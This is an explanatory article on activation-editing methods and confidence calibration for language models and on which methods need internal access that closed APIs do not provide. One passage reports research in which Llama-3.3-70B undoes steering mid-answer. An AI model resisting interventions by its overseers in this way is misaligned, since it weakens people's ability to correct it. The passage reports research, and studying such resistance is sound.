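# Activation editing and confidence control: what each method needs and what works on closed AI models

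## Model internals, access levels and measures of confidence

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models, which sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently. Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. Activation editing changes the numbers a model computes internally while it runs, to make its output more truthful or change it in some other chosen way. Confidence control estimates how likely an answer is to be right, without changing those numbers, and uses the estimate to decide whether to state the answer and how firmly.

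Activation editing requires access to a model's internals, while some forms of confidence control need only text. This difference matters because many of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are closed. Their developers don't release the weights (the billions of numbers learned in training), and outsiders send text to an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, and run it.

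### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" to show how question answering reduces to predicting the next word.

The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each number identifies one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, a list of numbers, and the model combines it with information about the token's position. The question is now a sequence of vectors, one per token. In Llama 3.1 405B, each vector holds 16,384 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, chapter on transformers).

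The vectors then pass through the layers, 126 of them in this model. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of the question can pick up something from "wrote" and "Species" further back. A feedforward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and the name has stuck. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the update to a single sum. Write $x_\ell$ for the residual stream at one token position as it enters layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the outputs of attention and the MLP at that position. Then:

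$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The equation is simplified. It omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part processes it, and it does not show that in a standard layer the MLP works on the stream after attention has added to it. Activation editing relies on the equation's additive form. At any layer, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Their experiments covered only toy models of at most two layers, but the additive structure is part of the architecture and holds at any size. So if an engineer adds a vector at layer 40, layer 41 and all the layers above it receive that vector as part of their input.

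After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". At temperature 1, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

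In the last step, called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. For the question about Darwin's book, "Charles" should be much more likely than any other token. The software appends "Charles" to the text and repeats the computation for the next position, where "Darwin" should be the most likely token. It continues until the model produces a token that marks the end.

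In Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream alone has about two million values at each token position (126 layers times 16,384 numbers), and the model uses all of that computation to choose one token out of 128,000. Someone with the right access could intervene at several points in this process.

| Point in the computation | What someone could read | What someone could change |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | The prompt | The wording of the prompt |
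| Residual stream at a chosen layer and position | The activation, for instance with a probe (a small classifier that detects a property such as truth) | The activation, for instance by adding a steering vector that pushes behaviour in one direction |
| Logits and probabilities | The score of each candidate token | The temperature, or the scores of particular tokens |
| Sampled token | The text of the answer | The token from which generation continues |
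| Weights | The parameters themselves | The parameters, through further training |

Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes the context and the activations but not the weights. In a loose sense, then, anyone who types a prompt is editing activations. The edit is indirect, because the model computes the activations from the user's words and the user cannot set them to chosen values.

### Levels of access

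With text-only access, a user sends a prompt and receives an answer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text, and that may contain one or more language models along with pre-processing and filters. The user can vary the prompt, repeat it and compare the answers. The user can also ask for a probability, but the number in the reply is not guaranteed to match the probability inside the model. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis, where a model will readily list its second and third choices with percentages that need not have any fixed relation to its output distribution. The answer also reflects the whole product, including any hidden system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and undisclosed sampling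 settings.

At the next level of access, the provider also returns the log-probability of each output token, which is the logarithm of its probability, and sometimes those of a few likely alternatives. In the miniature example, "all" has a log-probability of ln 0.44, or about −0.82. A user can then see whether the output token "Charles" had a probability of 0.97 or 0.35, which the text alone doesn't show. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so for the listed tokens, log-probabilities give almost as much information as logits.

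Log-probabilities have two limitations. First, they apply to a string of tokens, not to the claim the string makes, so the model divides its probability for a single answer among wordings such as "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin". Second, only some APIs return them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now several generations old, that provided the full distribution or the probability of a token the user chooses.

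In provider-run fine-tuning, a customer uploads example prompts and answers, and the provider trains the model further on them on its own servers. The customer then gets text from the altered model. This is the first access level at which an outsider can change the weights, though without seeing them before or after. The change can be quite small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that Jurafsky and Martin describe, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix of side 16,384 and a correction of rank 16, this means training about half a million numbers instead of 268 million.

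Fine-tuning access lets users change a model but gives them no new way to inspect it. Ranking it above log-probabilities on a single scale of access is therefore slightly awkward, since a provider can offer either without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning as a separate level between ordinary API access and downloadable weights.

Activation access covers the residual stream, with separate permissions for reading and writing. A researcher needs read permission to run a probe, and both permissions to steer the model. Neither probing nor steering requires a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which outsiders can run any process on a system but cannot copy its parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, offers something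 close to this for open-weight models, which it hosts so that researchers can work with their internal states. Michaelov and colleagues found no closed model that exposes its internal states.

Someone who has the weights gets everything above, plus the full output distribution and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if any internal number changed slightly. Their copy of the model also stays the same, which matters a good deal for work on confidence. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A user who had measured in March how often the model was right when it sounded sure would have had to measure again in June.

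People often group these levels into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but definitions vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), written for outside safety evaluators, includes fine-tuning on custom data and observing activations in its "grey-box" level. Its "white-box" level adds changing activations and full access to gradients. For someone working through a commercial API, a narrower usage is more practical, with black-box meaning text alone, grey-box meaning text plus some extra such as log-probabilities, and white-box meaning activations and weights. Under the wider usage, a method described as needing "only grey-box access" may require something no commercial provider sells.

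### Factuality and confidence

Factuality is agreement between an output's claims and the facts. A failure of factuality is called a hallucination, which Wang and Zhang (2026) describe in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* as a response that seems plausible but is factually wrong or lacks sufficient support.

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, meant to show how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Wang and Zhang write it as $C(x, y)$, for question $x$ and answer $y$, and distinguish it from an uncertainty score $U(x)$, which describes how unstable the model's answers to $x$ are. One score usually rises as the other falls, but this pattern can fail when a model repeats the same mistake every time, because its answers are stable but wrong.

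A system can use a confidence score to decide whether to hedge its wording, decline to answer (abstention), check the claim against a source, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. The right choice depends partly on where the doubt comes from, which a single score does not record. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity in the request, which calls for a clarifying question, from a gap in the model's knowledge, which calls for a search or a referral.

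A single answer can't show that a confidence score is bad, because even a good score should sometimes assign 0.3 to a true answer and 0.9 to a false one. Judging a score requires many answers whose correctness is known, and two separate checks.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score $c$ is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. For example, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the condition is $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every value $p$ that $c$ takes.

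Discrimination is the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A score can be well calibrated without discriminating, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and a program assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. That score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad, as Lin and colleagues note of constant predictors in general. If another program gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, it ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, because every answer it scores at 0.98 is wrong.

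The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer $i$ has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong answer $j$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)$$

A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Only the order counts, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

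For calibration, the common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

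$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Five answers are far too few to judge a real system, but they are enough to show how the three measures behave.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| C | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| D | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| E | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

The squared errors sum to 1.38, so the Brier score is 1.38 / 5 = 0.276. More than half of the total comes from answer B, the confident mistake.

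This ECE calculation uses one bin for each distinct confidence value. At 0.9, one of the two answers was right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4. At 0.8, the only answer was right, so the gap is 0.2. At 0.6, one of the two answers was right, so the gap is 0.1. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.24.

AUROC compares each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. A ties with B and beats E. C loses to B and beats E. D loses to B and ties with E. Two wins and two ties, with each tie counting as half a point, give 3 points out of 6, or an AUROC of 0.5. The confidence scores look reasonable at a glance, but they rank these answers no better than chance. A system that gave all five answers would be wrong 40% of the time, while one with a cut-off that kept only answers with confidence above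 0.85 would be wrong half the time.

The Brier score combines the two properties, and a decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy separates them again. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, here 0.076. The second is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. It is 0.040 here and is subtracted, because lower Brier scores are better. The third term depends only on the overall share of correct answers and is 0.240 here. The total is 0.076 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.276. Giving all five answers a confidence of 0.6 would have scored 0.240, so these varied confidences did worse than a constant that doesn't distinguish between answers. Resolution is above zero despite the chance-level AUROC because accuracy was higher at 0.8 than at the other levels. Resolution includes any difference in accuracy between levels, even when higher confidence goes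 with lower accuracy.

Published figures deserve some suspicion, especially ECE, because its value depends on the bins. Merging 0.8 and 0.9 into one bin lowers the ECE of the same five answers from 0.24 to 0.16, with no change in the model or the score. Lin and colleagues report that such choices can reverse the ranking of competing methods. AUROC can also mislead when the score comes from log-probabilities. Long outputs accumulate lower totals, so if long answers also tend to be wrong more often, a score that tracks only length will look informative. It is probably safest to look for all three numbers, together with the binning rule and the result for a constant score as a baseline.

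Multiplying calibrated confidences also may not give a calibrated result. This matters for agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. Lin and colleagues show the problem with a single coin toss. Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated, but the product, 0.25, is half the true chance that both succeed. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the true chance is zero.

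## What each method must read or change inside the model

Some methods that work on a model's internals only read activations, while others also change them. Some steering methods also need gradients to construct their vectors.

### Probes and hidden-state confidence scores

To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through a model, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token position, and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from the saved activations. The model doesn't change. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They turned its reference answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and ran every pair through LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta.

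Their probes read attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Li and colleagues saved each head's output $x$ at the last token of the answer and trained one probe per head:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x)$$

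The vector $w$ holds the probe's learned weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best probe, on a head in layer 14, labelled 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. A single probe that read all the heads at once reached 84.4%, so a linear classifier gained little from the other heads.

Li and colleagues also reported a 40% difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's generated answers. They take this as evidence that a model can hold information about what is true and still write something false. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because random guessing would label about half the pairs correctly, and writing a true answer has no such baseline. A probe trained on TruthfulQA may also partly detect features shared by popular misconceptions rather than falsehood in general.

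Hidden-state uncertainty scores often come from the same procedure with a different training label. The researcher has the model answer many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the mark. The probe's output looks like a probability, but it needs the same calibration checks as any other confidence score.

### The logit lens and DoLa

A probe needs labelled examples. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs none, because it reuses the matrix that converts the final layer's vector into logits. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write it as follows, with $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ for that matrix:

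$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}(h_\ell W_U)$$

The result is roughly the next-token distribution the model would produce if layer $\ell$ were its last. Computing it at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) uses these intermediate predictions to choose the next token. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed that LLaMA-7B's predictions for names and dates, such as "Wole Soyinka" or "1986", kept changing until the last few layers, while its predictions for function words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers. They reasoned that factual knowledge enters late, so tokens whose probability rises late should get extra weight.

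At each generated token, DoLa computes the final distribution $q_N$ and the logit-lens distributions of several earlier layers. It picks the earlier layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Each candidate token $x$ then gets the score

$$s(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

and a softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities. DoLa excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, since otherwise an absurd token could win by rising from almost nothing to very little.

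Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.50 at both the early layer and the final one, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding would favour Seattle. The ratio of final to early probability is 1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, so if no other token passes the cut-off, DoLa gives Olympia a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89. DoLa leaves the activations unchanged and alters only the probabilities from which the software picks the token.

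DoLa originally raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6% to 63.8% on a TruthfulQA multiple-choice measure, which gives the share of probability that falls on true answers. Da Silva and colleagues found that part of this gain came from a scoring step that omitted the softmax and so could favour answers by their length. Correcting the step lowered the score to 52%. They then tried DoLa on nine more models. Pythia 6.9B also gained, from 37% to 52%, but no Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or OLMo model improved by more than one point, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 63% to 46%. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, which would leave an early layer with little to contrast. DoLa's assumption about where facts enter the model seems to hold for some models and fail for many others.

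### Replacing an activation or adding to it

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with a vector from elsewhere, often from another run. Researchers use it to find out which part of a network carries a piece of information. If a patch from a prompt about France changes the answer to a question about Italy's capital from "Rome" to "Paris", the patched location probably carries the country. Da Silva and colleagues give a formula that covers both patching and steering:

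$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ replaces the activation with the vector $v$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ keeps the activation and adds a multiple of $v$ to it, which is called steering.

Steering methods differ mainly in where $v$ comes from. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which takes $v$ from one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The software records both prompts' activations at the same layer, subtracts one from the other and multiplies the difference by a chosen strength. It then adds the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, a vector for weddings put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without it.

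One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair has one example that shows the behaviour, with activation $h_i^+$, and one that shows its opposite, with activation $h_i^-$:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

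The average of the differences equals the difference of the two class means, so people also call this difference-of-means steering.

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose two truthful examples give (3, 0) and (1, 2), and their untruthful partners give (0, 2) and (0, 0). The class means are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so $v$ = (2, 0). To steer at strength 0.5, the software adds (1, 0), which changes an activation of (0.5, 3) to (1.5, 3). The first number moves towards the truthful mean. The second doesn't change because its differences within the two pairs, −2 and +2, cancelled in the average.

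### Layers, positions and repeated edits

Steering this way requires choosing a layer, and the best one depends on the model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four models for seven behaviours. The most effective layers were between 11 and 16 in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28.

Methods also differ in which token positions they read or change. CAA computes its vector from the activation at the position that carries the answer. The original CAA method then adds the vector at every position after the prompt, but not within the prompt. Other studies also add it to the prompt's tokens, including *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) and Ong, Sim and colleagues' *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026).

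CAA has to repeat the addition at each generated token because the model builds a new residual stream at each position. That stream starts from the token's embedding, without anything the software added at earlier positions. Attention can carry over some of the earlier effect, and Activation Addition relies on this when it edits only the start of the prompt. CAA acts directly on every new token, so a 300-token answer needs about 300 additions. Each addition takes almost no compute, but the engineer must control the software that runs the model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this requirement as white-box access at every generation step.

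### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues built on their probes, applies difference-of-means steering to a few attention heads. It ranks all heads by probe accuracy and keeps the best $K$. For each of these it takes the direction $\theta$ from the mean activation of false answers to the mean activation of true ones, and measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along that direction. While the model generates, ITI shifts the output of each selected head by $\alpha$ standard deviations:

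$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_\ell^h\left(\text{Att}_\ell^h(P_\ell^h x_\ell) + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^h\,\theta_\ell^h\right)$$

Here $P$ maps the residual stream into the head's smaller space, Att brings in information from other positions, and $Q$ maps the result back. For heads outside the top $K$, $\theta$ is zero. The equation leaves out the MLP. Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$, so they changed fewer than 5% of the heads.

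The main score multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't score well by always replying that it has no comment. The results are percentages for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions.

| Model and method | True and informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 |
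| LLaMA-7B with example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-7B with example answers and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 |

Alpaca's score doubled, which is the figure people usually cite. The gain for LLaMA-7B was smaller than the gain from putting example answers in the prompt. Vicuna became much more truthful but less informative. Dividing the first column by the second suggests that its informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Raising $\alpha$ further made models answer more and more questions with "I have no comment". LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model scored the written answers, and a human check of LLaMA-7B's answers found that the GPT-3 model slightly overestimated their truthfulness.

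The choice of direction mattered a good deal. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, from the same baseline of 30.5%, pushing along a random direction gave 31.2%. Pushing along the probe's weights, the direction that best separates true from false answers, gave 34.8%, while the difference of means gave 42.3%. Without retuning, the TruthfulQA vectors also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and about 4.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

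ITI adds the same vector at every token, so Li and colleagues could also store it in the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. The edit then applies without special software, but storing it requires access to the weights.

These 2023 results come from 7-billion-parameter models that were weak even then. They showed that a vector built from a few hundred labelled examples could change how often a model wrote something true. They are a poor guide to what ITI would do for a current model, which makes far fewer of the mistakes TruthfulQA was designed to provoke.

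### Sparse autoencoders

Difference-of-means methods need examples of the target behaviour. A sparse autoencoder offers a catalogue of directions that a researcher can search instead. It is a separate network, trained on a model's saved activations, that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The vector $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given activation. Some directions match recognisable topics or styles. To steer, the engineer adds a multiple of one $d_i$ to the activation or holds its $f_i$ at a high value. Anthropic did this to its own closed model with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge inappropriately all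 the time.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary works only for the model and layer whose activations it was trained on, so someone must train one before steering with it. This kind of steering has had mixed results. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, cite comparisons in which it did worse than vectors computed or learned directly from examples, and others in which it lowered the model's general abilities. They left it out of their own tests partly because the dictionaries often lack a clean direction for important concepts.

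### Vectors found with gradients

An optimised steering vector comes from a search. The researcher writes examples of the desired output $y_i$ for prompts $x_i$, and looks for the vector that makes those outputs most probable when the software adds it at layer $\ell$:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\; h_\ell + v)$$

To improve $v$, the software computes a gradient for each number in it, working backwards from the output through every layer down to layer $\ell$. The weights stay fixed. Once the search ends, the engineer applies $v$ like any other vector, without computing more gradients.

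Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Methods that learned an intervention from gradients or other training generally caused fewer side effects for the same effect than methods that computed a direction from averages or took it from a dictionary. One explanation they offer is that training tests a vector against the model's output, which averaging activations does not do. However, difference-of-means steering kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, while ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction by gradient descent, needed more examples.

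*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* also uses gradients, to search for a string of tokens that, placed after the prompt, produces nearly the same activations as adding a given vector. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the string reproduced the effect almost perfectly and worked across prompts and models. Using the string requires only text access, but finding it required access to a model's internals. German is also an easy target, since anyone can get German answers by asking for them.

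### Evidence on reliability

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt language models, rates difference-based and optimised steering as reliable under standard settings and gives sparse-autoencoder steering a mixed rating. Studies that look at individual inputs, or at abilities other than the one targeted, are less favourable to steering.

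Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Every type moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and often went the opposite way. Steering can therefore make answers to some questions worse even when it improves answers on average. Braun's master's thesis on the same problem, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), suggests that the model represents some behaviours in ways too complicated for a single straight direction to capture.

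A researcher can partly predict these failures from the activations alone. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two classes:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The two traces are the variances of the positive and negative activations, summed over all their dimensions. In the toy example, the squared length is 4, the truthful activations have a total variance of 2 and the untruthful ones a total variance of 1, so the ratio is 4/3. Tighter clusters with the same means would give a higher ratio. Across six models and 38 datasets, five of them about truthfulness, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector moved the model's choices. It is a quick check to run before steering. The tests used only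 CAA and multiple-choice questions, though, and a vector that scores well could still spoil free-form text.

Raj measured how much steering harms a model's other abilities. For each combination of model, behaviour and direction, he looked for the strength with the largest effect that lowered none of three general benchmark scores by more than a fixed number of points, then tested that strength on new questions. With a one-point limit, 32 of 56 combinations had no usable strength, and only 9 of the other 24 showed a clear effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that the one-point result may partly reflect statistical noise. The vectors he chose under the three-point limit also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the three benchmarks, by 10.24 points on average, but that test had only 64 questions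 and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings.

In Raj's hallucination tests, steering worked as intended in seven of eight cases when the model had to choose between two given answers from TruthfulQA. When the model wrote its own answers, an AI judge gave the unsteered models an average hallucination score of 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards hallucination raised the score to about 2.08, and so did steering away from it. This test used only 24 prompts, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Still, a vector that improves multiple-choice scores may not reduce false statements in ordinary writing.

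Steering can also change behaviours other than the target. Ong and colleagues steered three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, towards one behaviour at a time and scored the output on 67 behaviours. Each vector shifted roughly 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. The typical significant shift was small, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007. The effect between two behaviours sometimes reversed depending on which one was the target. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

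Yang and colleagues likewise found that side effects generally grew with steering strength, and that no steering method had a stronger effect than a prompt without also causing more side effects. When the prompts changed from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, difference-of-means steering kept only 46% of its overall gain on the smaller Gemma model. Goyal and Daumé found, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, that a vector can pass the usual checks and still disturb behaviours closely related to its target when inputs are unusual. In their tests, one gradient-optimised vector cut the MMLU accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62% to 33%, while four other methods lowered it by at most three points.

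Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The few tests on larger models suggest that they may partly undo the edit. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) used sparse-autoencoder directions to push models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted its own answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. It did so explicitly at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did so less often. Switching off 26 sparse-autoencoder directions linked to this recovery reduced the rate of repeated attempts by a quarter. The same tendency could work against steering that users want.

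*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports a much smaller experiment, which tried to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a type of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at moderate steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent first. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend. The vectors came from single word pairs, and the author suspects that forcing a specific false fact is unusually hard. Steering towards the truth might be easier, but this experiment did not test that. It is still unclear whether steering works at scale, because the evidence against it is a 3.8% recovery rate and a few trivia questions, while the evidence for it comes from 7-billion-parameter models.

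### Access by method

None of these methods can run on text or log-probabilities alone, although the reason differs from one to another.

| Method | What it reads | What it writes | Would text or log-probabilities do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe or hidden-state uncertainty score | Activations at a chosen layer and position | Nothing | No. Scores based on text or log-probabilities are different methods |
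| Logit lens | Residual stream at intermediate layers, and the output matrix | Nothing | No. Log-probabilities describe only the final layer |
| DoLa | Intermediate and final layers at each generated token | Next-token probabilities, but no activations | No. It needs the distributions of earlier layers |
| Activation patching | Activations from one run | Replaces activations in another run | No. Text cannot set an activation to a chosen value |
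| Activation Addition | Activations for one pair of prompts | Adds a vector near the start of the prompt | No. A prompt changes activations only indirectly |
| Contrastive activation addition | Activations for hundreds of pairs | Adds a vector at every position after the prompt | No. The software must edit the residual stream at each new token |
| Inference-time intervention | Outputs of all attention heads on labelled answers | Shifts selected heads at each token, or changes bias terms once | No. Even the one-time change needs the weights |
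| Sparse-autoencoder steering | Many activations, to train the dictionary | Adds a dictionary direction or fixes its strength | No. Training and steering both need activations |
| Optimised steering vector | Activations and gradients | Adds the vector that the search found | No. A text suffix can imitate some vectors, but finding it takes gradients |

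## What closed APIs allow and why activation edits cannot pass through them

To edit an activation through an API, a user would need a request field that takes a vector and adds it at a chosen layer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document no such field. They do offer, or used to offer, several controls close to the model's output that could be mistaken for ways to edit activations.

### Settings in late 2026

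Current flagship models write out reasoning before the visible answer, and their providers have removed many older controls. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a request must leave out temperature, top-p (which limits sampling to the most probable tokens) and log-probabilities unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, so neither offers log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support "none", so a developer who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol loses log-probabilities.

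Users of Claude Fable 5.2 can't switch the reasoning off either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also rules out setting temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on how many candidate tokens sampling considers). The API returns an error if a request includes a prefill (opening words of the answer for the model to continue) or forces the model to call a tool.

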